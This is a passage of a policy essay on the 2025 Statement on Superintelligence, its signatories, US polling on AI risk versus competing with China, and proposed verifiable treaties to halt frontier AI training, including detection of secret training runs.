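The *Statement on Superintelligence* is thirty words long and calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in. Hardin's press release is now dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on the day it happened. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October. The Future of Life Institute now counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as the 2023 letter has, though few people signed after the first month.

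The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on systems stronger than GPT-4. The 2025 statement sets no period and doesn't use an existing model as a benchmark. It covers a kind of system that nobody had built, so a law on its terms would not have forced any company to withdraw a product. But the prohibition would be much harder to end. Supporters of the 2023 pause would have had to argue for extending it after six months, whereas the prohibition would remain until developers showed that both conditions had been met.

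No one is assigned to decide whether either condition has been met. Experts disagree widely about the danger, and the institute does not say how many dissenters a "broad" consensus could include. Public buy-in might mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a series of favourable polls. Anyone drafting a law from the sentence would have to settle these points and decide how to recognise a project that was close to superintelligence.

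Stuart Russell's claim that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense fits the first condition better than the second. He called it a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". Drug companies face a similar rule, since they can sell a new medicine once they have shown that it is safe. But a developer who satisfied every scientist would still need the public's agreement, which is not a safety measure. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, was less careful about the word and titled its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, stressed the time limit in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The proposal is probably best described as a "conditional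 prohibition".

The statement does not mention China, name an enforcer, or say whether one country should stop before the others. Its preamble partly explains these omissions, saying that the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. They therefore needed signatures more than legal detail, and almost any further clause would have lost them some. A demand that the United States stop first would have put off hawks, and a demand for a treaty would have put off people who distrust international bodies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. But because the statement left out divisive clauses to attract such a broad group, a signature doesn't show what the person would do if China carried on.

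Hardin also writes that the signatories were not asking to slow AI development, and that they wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education. This should appeal to China hawks, because American companies could keep competing with China in everything short of superintelligence. It is less clear that they could do so in practice, because the strongest models are general-purpose, and training that makes a model a better programmer may also bring it closer to superintelligence.

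### The evangelical leaders

Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. Moore wants rapid work on tools that cure diseases, but not on "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He called building such machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary".

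Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected more to how the race is being run. He warned against building superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and against machines "we cannot control". His wording is compatible with building superintelligence slowly and under moral limits, which is not obviously true of Moore's.

Neither man mentioned China in the remarks the institute published. A China hawk would especially dispute Moore's word "unnecessary". Even if nobody needs superintelligence to cure cancer, a country might think it needs it because an enemy is building it. Moore's argument therefore works best if everyone stops, or if he is right that nobody could control superintelligence, in which case the enemy would gain nothing by having it.

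### Mark Beall's two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, gave the most direct answer to the China objection of any signatory on the right or from the security world. In testimony to the House China committee four months before the statement came out, Beall (2025) said that the United States was in two AI races with China.

The first is a race for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and Beall wants to win it. He told the committee that letting Chinese military researchers buy, steal and download American technology was a dereliction of duty. He asked for "deregulation and acceleration" at home, and for American AI to reach allies before they were forced to choose Chinese AI. Much of this is consistent with the views of Vance and Sacks.

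The second is a race towards superintelligence, which Beall said "cannot be won – only survived". He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. He proposed a dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence alone. With suitable verification, he said, "maybe there could be a deal".

So Beall accepts that arriving first is decisive, or at least very valuable, for ordinary AI, but not for superintelligence. This lets him be a hawk and sign the statement. His position has two weak points. Work on ordinary AI and superintelligence uses the same chips, laboratories and often the same models, so accelerating the first may also speed up the second. He also said that superintelligence would be an existential danger if any nation built it, "and particularly a hostile nation". If it matters who builds it, a hawk has a reason not to stop alone.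 Beall's testimony asked for a verified deal, which the statement does not require, so his signature fits his testimony better if he read the prohibition as one that China would join.

### Admiral Mullen and the former White House officials

Mike Mullen held the most senior post in the armed forces, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Hardin lists him among the national security signatories but doesn't give his reasons. His name still matters somewhat to hawks because of his former rank and because serving Pentagon officials had opposed even a six-month pause in 2023. But it would be a guess to say that he thinks the United States should stop if China doesn't.

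Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed as well. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, explained why he signed. He called artificial general intelligence a common challenge for humanity and said that until developers know it cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". His requirement resembles the statement's first condition. Like the evangelical leaders, he did not say what to do about a country that released it anyway.

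### Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck

The positions of the best-known signatories on the right are the hardest to determine. The institute's release has no quotation from Bannon or from Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media. In *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin reports that neither immediately answered a request for comment from Reuters, and interprets Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right.

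WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* recounts that Bannon voiced that unease in public in September 2025, when he denounced AI from the main stage of the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Speakers there attacked transhumanism, the project of altering or surpassing human beings through technology. At another session, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith". Critics who think in those terms see the American companies as a threat to the country, so they see little value in beating China with those companies' help.

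Bannon is also harshly critical of China. According to NonZero, he sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP" going into commercial breaks on his podcast. His recorded remarks on China suggest a reply to the objection, though they do not amount to one. In remarks reported by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, he described America's economic dealings with Beijing as a "Faustian pact" that had enriched an adversary and the tech oligarchs at the American people's expense. He said the United States had to isolate China to contain it. He wanted to send hundreds of thousands of Chinese students "home" because, he argued, the Communist Party needs technical expertise to succeed.

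If China depends on outside expertise, cutting off that expertise would slow China down, and the United States could safely slow down too. That would answer the premise that China could advance without American help, and Bannon would not have to trust Beijing. This is an inference from what he said about containment; he was not discussing a ban on superintelligence. The obvious problem is that students sent home would take their training with them, and China already has its own engineers who can build strong models.

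The alternative is a treaty, which according to NonZero would be hard for Bannon's side to accept. MAGA Republicans have traditionally opposed global governance, and cooperation with China in particular. But the newsletter noted that on one day in spring 2026, Max Tegmark both appeared on Bannon's podcast and joined Bernie Sanders and two Chinese experts online. It expressed hope for a coalition of left and right behind international rules, but conceded that this was "a pretty wild dream".

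Beck's position on China and superintelligence is even less clear. The strongest evidence that he sincerely supported the statement he signed is that he endorsed the same demand again in March 2026, as part of a longer document.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans at Tegmark's invitation, without knowing who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside trade unionists and the progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president. The institute's staff had seen corporate interests dominate similar meetings, so the institute left out the AI industry.

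The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim all endorsed it. So did Humans First, the movement Amy Kremer chairs, and Joe Allen, who had moved there from Bannon's podcast. Allen told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly such different people agreed. At least 94 percent of those present approved each of the declaration's positions.

One of its 33 principles, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the October demand with both conditions. Another is stricter in one respect, because it has no provision for lifting its restriction. It would bar anyone from designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, this would permanently forbid the recursive self-improvement that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to deter, even if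 scientists later found a safe way to do it.

Most of the other principles are about children, jobs, monopolies, privacy and legal liability, which helps to explain the agreement. A teachers' union and an evangelical association can both want chatbots kept from manipulating children, whatever they think of superintelligence. The endorsers again left China out. They called for democratic authority over major transitions but did not say what a democracy should do when an authoritarian rival chooses differently.

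When the declaration came out, the institute was already running an advertising campaign for AI safety rules in five states. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, put the budget at up to $8 million, 4 percent of what the industry's backers had pledged to their political committees. As a charity, the institute could not endorse candidates in the midterm elections.

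### Objections from the government, industry and hawks

Dastin reports that many in the technology industry and the US government had opposed such pauses, arguing that the worries were unwarranted and that stopping would hurt innovation and growth. Transformer contrasted the statement with the views of Michael Kratsios, who had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the week before. These criticisms don't depend on China, because if superintelligence poses no special danger, there is no reason to prohibit it even without rivals. Russell replies that the developers themselves give extinction a significant chance, so the sceptics in government have to explain why the developers are wrong.

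Hawkish critics accept, at least for argument's sake, that governments might want limits, but they dispute that China would obey them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued in July that Beijing strongly prefers arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat". The institute said that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. It cited Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's conduct under nuclear arms control.

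This is a serious objection to any agreement that leaves each government to police itself, but less so to one with inspectors. It applies to the October statement mainly because the statement does not say who would enforce the prohibition. If Congress copied the thirty words into law, American courts would enforce them in California, but nobody would in Beijing. Beall avoids this problem by asking for verification first. The other signatories have not said whether they agree.

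Some critics attacked the coalition. The *New York Post* columnist Lydia Moynihan, quoted by NonZero, wrote that "Socialists, Hollywood unions, Jan. 6 organizers and Chinese government officials" were now aligned in trying to slow American AI "under the guise of saving humanity". People can support the same measure for opposite reasons, so such an alignment would not show that the measure serves China. The charge also fits Bannon poorly, because he wants to bring down the Chinese Communist Party.

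NonZero answers the wider complaint by arguing that national rules need international ones, because companies can build data centres abroad. It cites the Biden administration's campaign for a minimum tax on multinational companies, which 136 countries agreed to set at 15 percent. The main obstacle was opposition in the United States. The precedent shows that many governments can agree to stop undercutting one another, but the hawks believe a country that cheats on a superintelligence agreement might gain everything, rather than just some tax revenue.

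### The poll published with the statement

The Future of Life Institute also released a poll, summarized in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. In a separate question, 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

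The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the full results of an online survey of 2,000 adults, which the pollster Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Before answering, people read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance" on virtually all cognitive tasks, that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Few voters know this much about the subject, so the poll measures opinion after a short briefing.

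The 64 percent combines the 30 percent who said never and the 34 percent who said only after confirmation that the technology could be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer. Only the second group's view roughly matches the statement. Tegmark overstated the data in the press release when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5 percent from 100. But 16 percent of the sample were content for companies to develop superhuman AI as fast as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16 percent had no clear position. Republicans made up 47 percent of those who were content.

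The survey also offers some support for the hawks. When people rated possible reasons for developing superhuman AI, 59 percent called competing with other countries a good one. Since 64 percent wanted development held back or forbidden, at least 23 percent of the sample held both views.

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute tested the demand again in a poll of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until both conditions were met, and 9 percent disagreed. Asked to choose between two broader visions of AI, 73 percent of Trump voters preferred human control and strong rules, while 14 percent preferred fast progress and light regulation. The institute's summary of the case for speed cited markets and engineering but did not mention China, the reason many Republicans would give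 for moving fast.

### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, shows the effect of wording most clearly. Respondents considered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe, which is closer to the 2023 pause than to a ban on superintelligence. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, concluded that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting the unregulated option.

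Yet 83 percent of Republicans in the same survey agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is a conditional prohibition, similar to the first half of the October statement. Part of the difference is that smarter-than-human AI is more alarming than the next model. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative. But the result suggests that Russell had a practical reason to avoid the word "ban".

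### Polls that name China

Voters who favour caution on AI might change their minds if they thought it would lose the United States its lead. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 registered voters wanted a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want speed, though most still chose caution. The question did not include losing the lead as a consequence of caution, so respondents could choose caution and assume that America would stay ahead.

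In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would accept stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead in AI to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority would. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it.

The Politico Poll of September 2026 was less favorable to campaigners. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports its finding that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Americans were nevertheless split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. "Stricter rules" may sound like a smaller sacrifice than "slow down", even when both questions mention falling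 behind. By September the president was also arguing loudly against a slowdown, which may have moved some of his voters.

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken the same week. Most wanted to slow AI and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These answers are compatible only if the United States can slow down and still outpace China.

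In an older poll, online by July 2024, America's New Majority Project asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, but two-thirds still did not choose that option.

Polls that ask separately about controlling AI and competing with China don't make respondents choose between the two. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that about 8 in 10 adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it highly important, and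 only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

Another difficulty in asking people whether they would give up the American lead is that few of them believe it exists. In June 2026, 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the United States was ahead of China in AI, while a larger share in each party said China was ahead. Someone who thinks China is already winning may see little to lose from a pause, or may want to go faster to catch up.

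### What Republicans say about a deal with China

The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found that 77 percent of Republican voters would back Trump in negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 9 percent would oppose it. Morning Consult conducted the poll among 750 Republicans in May 2026. The 77 percent is the most encouraging figure for supporters of a treaty, but the question was heavily loaded. It said that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", keep terrorists from using AI for attacks, keep AI away from nuclear weapons and ensure that America set the global standard. It did not ask Republicans to accept any limit on what American companies could build.

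Support is lower without Trump's name and the promise of victory. The AI Policy Institute found that 49 percent of Republicans favoured coordinating with allies on AI standards, although allies are much easier to trust than China. In the same survey, 72 percent of Republicans supported controls on AI exports to adversaries. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 58 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, wanted a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

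America's New Majority Project also asked whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, and 82 percent of Republicans did not. This is consistent with ARI's 77 percent, because a Republican can want Trump to negotiate and still expect Beijing to cheat. Such a voter would probably want to know how cheating would be detected, but ARI's question did not mention inspections.

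## Treaties and conditional pauses designed to answer the China objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced one of the most detailed plans for a verifiable treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would stop together and each could check that the other had stopped.

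They challenge the premise that China would not halt or would not keep its word. They accept that the United States leads and that stopping alone would achieve little. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, and they concede that neither government was worried enough to sign it.

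### Parties and limits on training

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides only by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit some as members. A technical body would set limits and track chips from day to day, but either government could veto its decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft is bilateral because the two countries lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. Unlike an earlier version, which relied on a strong central authority, the draft leaves most of the checking to the two governments and their intelligence services. This should suit an administration that has rejected global control of AI.

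The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the limits apply to training compute.

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must disclose its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
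- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and governments cannot recall the ones that anyone can download.

These limits are severe. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, three times the maximum, and Hawley's testing bill would apply only above 10^26, a hundred times the maximum. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical tools and self-driving cars. But no American company could legally train a successor to its flagship model. Scher and colleagues present the draft as a way to put the October 2025 statement into practice, but the statement's organisers said they were not asking to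 slow AI development. If a prohibition requires limits like these, that claim is hard to defend.

### Finding and watching the chips

Governments can enforce the limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require each government, within 120 days, to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Each government would also have to give the technical body a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work.

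Inspectors would then monitor what the chips do, using cameras, power readings and measurements of network traffic. They could rerun a declared job to see whether the result matched. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a company with slow connections could still answer its customers' questions but would struggle to train a large model. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

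New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

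### Restrictions on research

A limit on compute alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

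Each government would punish forbidden research at home. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do it, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total. But they admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI, and spies might miss them.

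In the United States, the ban would probably also end up in court. Since 1946, the law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Either government could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and both governments sit on the council. Read literally, the draft lets China block any inspection on its territory. A hawk would be right to insist on changing this. If inspections went ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel them, neither could block one by itself.

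The draft gives a suspicious government other options. It could keep watching with satellites and spies, and the other side would promise not to hide forbidden work from them. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A government with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act without the council's permission. It would normally begin with sanctions, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, except that the treaty would set the red lines in advance.

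Countries that stayed outside the agreement would generally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from its members. They would also face the same threat of force.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. MIRI's draft would require a country to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Making China or the United States give up their equipment before leaving would be much harder than stopping North Korea.

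The agreement has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might need to last for decades. One objection, quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *New report*, is that the plan has no exit. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the Executive Council would decide, so either government could keep the ban in force indefinitely. An American president who thought superintelligence had become safe would need Beijing's consent to build it. Without that consent, the United States would have to withdraw from the agreement and give up the chips it needed.

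### What Washington would give up first

Under the draft, the United States would give up very little AI capability before China signs, because the limits would bind both countries at the same time. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path to an agreement, in which the two governments start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would stop training only after negotiating the limits and testing ways to verify them. The United States would therefore reveal some information early, but American companies would keep training until Chinese companies also had to stop.

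The plan fails if China refuses, because half of its governing council would be missing. Washington could still ask its allies to halt, but the six-month estimate gives it little reason to. The measures against outsiders would not help much, because China makes some of its own chips, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a far worse war than the one a treaty is supposed to prevent.

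### A secret training run

Suppose a government signs the agreement and then trains a model of just over 10^24 operations in a hidden building. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, assuming a fast number format and a chip working at half its maximum speed. The time the run takes is

time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15).

With 1,000 chips, that is about a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. At 700 watts each, they would draw 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling. The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and includes Scher and colleagues' ratings of how well foreign governments could detect each cluster from a distance.

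| H100s | Cost of chips | Power | Time to 10^24 | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 70 MW | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 700 kW | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 70 kW | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful |
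| 16 | $0.5 million | 11 kW | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful |

A building with 1,000 chips or fewer is hard to spot from outside, so other checks would have to find it. Scher and colleagues rate sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful even against a cluster of 100 chips. Sales records help less if the chips were smuggled, and the researchers estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough even at the low end to fill a hundred buildings of 1,000 chips each. Inspectors who got inside would recognise a data centre immediately, but someone would first have to tell them where to look, probably an engineer, supplier or technician if the project is small.

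Under the draft's timetable, authorities are supposed to find clusters of 10,000 chips on day 1, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run begun on day 1, with a margin of less than two days for 1,000 chips.

One such run would not produce superintelligence, since it would use only a third of the compute that went into DeepSeek's V3. The 1,000-chip cluster would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations. With 10,000 chips it would take about four months, but satellites could probably find the building that housed them. This is a good answer to the charge that China could easily cheat, because a secret project small enough to be hard to find would be too slow to overtake anyone.

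Algorithmic progress weakens that answer every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today, and in four years what takes about 8 × 10^25 today.

The size of a dangerous cluster would shrink at the same rate. What takes 16 H100s today would take about five after one year and less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. A single discovery could also use up years of safety margin at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, for example, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

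The technical body could lower the threshold quickly, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The main defence is therefore the research ban. Suppose the ban halved the pace of progress, so that each threefold gain took two years instead of one. The 16-chip limit would then take about five years to shrink to a single chip, instead of two and a half. But research is much harder to inspect than chips.

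In a July 2026 version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. At the historical rate, the operations needed to reach a given capability would have roughly halved in the eight months since the first version.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, first published by *Time* in late 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory calls on the United States, China and other countries to promise to halt unsafe training once AI gets too close to loss of control. Training could continue until AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, decided that point had come.

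Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the idea further in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Models above a compute threshold would need rigorous oversight, with audits of the models and of their developers' security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, loss of control is only one of the risks that could trigger a pause. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger audits, whereas crossing 10^24 would be illegal under MIRI's draft.

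A hawk could accept this treaty much more easily. Washington would give up nothing before China signed. Afterwards, American companies would accept audits, and they would stop only if the institutes told them to. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both countries to be effective, so it would not work if China refused to sign. The *Time* article admits that persuading China would be "a major geopolitical challenge" and offers no fallback. Scholefield and colleagues discuss other researchers' idea that certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which might add pressure. That could work on a small exporter, but China has a huge domestic market.

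The weak point of a conditional pause is its trigger. Under the 2024 proposal, companies could still develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year (1 in 50,000), the article's figure for nuclear reactors. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider model testing immature, and that Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The pause might therefore begin with the next general model if developers have to prove safety to this standard, or never begin if regulators have to prove danger.

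A hawk would also ask who does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to closely examine only models built in its own country, because the work requires security clearances and deep access. Each country would then judge its own models. As of March 2025, China had no official national institute, although five organisations together did similar work. Under political pressure, a Chinese institute could keep approving models after its American counterpart had ordered a halt.

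The treaty could shrink the American lead even if no one cheated. The leading country would probably reach the danger point first, and if the treaty let developers of weaker models continue, China could keep training until it caught up.

MIRI objects that the warning might come too late. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* argues that keeping open the option to stop later is not enough, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues add that delay gives governments time to build secret data centres. Delay also makes inspection harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must check how people use it as well as whether anyone is training another.

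### PauseAI's proposal

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also wants to act before any warning. It calls for a stop to the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee that they are safe, which it accepts might never happen. A system would count as more powerful if it used more than 10^25 operations in training, had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Smaller training runs, perhaps starting at a billion parameters, would need approval from an international agency.

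PauseAI's compute limit is ten times higher than MIRI's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a limit of 10^21 FLOP, which member countries would review every year. That limit is ten thousand times lower than PauseAI's. People who want to restrict AI evidently disagree about where the danger begins, and a government could exploit that disagreement to drag out negotiations.

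PauseAI asks more of the United States before China commits than MIRI or the Existential Risk Observatory does. It wants every UN member to sign a treaty, but it also says that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should implement this measure right now". Hawks object to the United States pausing before China does. PauseAI partly agrees with them, since it does not expect any country to hold back for long while others continue. But in its proposal, PauseAI does not say how long the United States should wait for China, or whether American companies should resume if China refuses.

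A hawk could support PauseAI's treaty but oppose the national pause that comes before it. PauseAI argues, in an answer quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that China should want the treaty too if the enforcement is good enough.

### The hawks' reply

Hawks reply that Beijing would sign and then cheat, as the National Institute for Public Policy predicts for AI arms control in general. They can point to the 2015 agreement between Xi Jinping and Barack Obama to renounce hacking for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking it. Hawks can also object that MIRI's draft would require the United States to give up too much sovereignty. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres and could stop an American company from training a model.

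Scher and colleagues answer that their plan does not depend on trust. They expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips. American inspectors would have the same rights in China as Chinese inspectors would have in the United States, and foreign inspectors could have less access to military sites. The researchers also point to the hundreds of inspections the superpowers carried out in the first few years of their 1991 nuclear arms treaty, and to the international inspectors who monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. They concede that these precedents show governments will accept such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI.

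Like Max Tegmark in 2023, they also think nobody can win the race, which would make cheating pointless. But a Chinese leader who expected his engineers to keep control of a superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat, and only the risk of getting caught would deter him.

### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

China's government has accepted narrower commitments on AI. In 2024 it agreed with the United States to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Neither that agreement nor the Paris declaration of February 2025 obliges China to stop training advanced models.

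In 2024 Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote a *Science* paper on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper recommended commitments that take effect if developers find specified dangerous capabilities in their models. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty builds on that recommendation. The three were not speaking for their government, but their support suggests that prominent Chinese researchers might accept a conditional halt.

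Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (17 June 2026) responded more warily to Anthropic's call for leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. It pointed out that only days earlier the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Chinese readers may suspect that American companies want a pause for commercial reasons, much as American hawks fear that China would use one to catch up.

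Scott Alexander doubts that Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously. In the same Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that they would worry more about trailing the United States by a year or two if they expected AI to start improving itself. He makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. If Alexander is right, Beijing might readily agree to give up superintelligence, because it does not expect to build it, but it would also have little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres to enforce the agreement.

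By July 2026, all 193 members of the United Nations had met in Geneva for a first dialogue on governing AI, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving further apart. In September the two countries agreed to hold their own dialogue, which would at least let American officials ask whether China would accept a halt.

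## The 2026 call to slow down and the Republican reply

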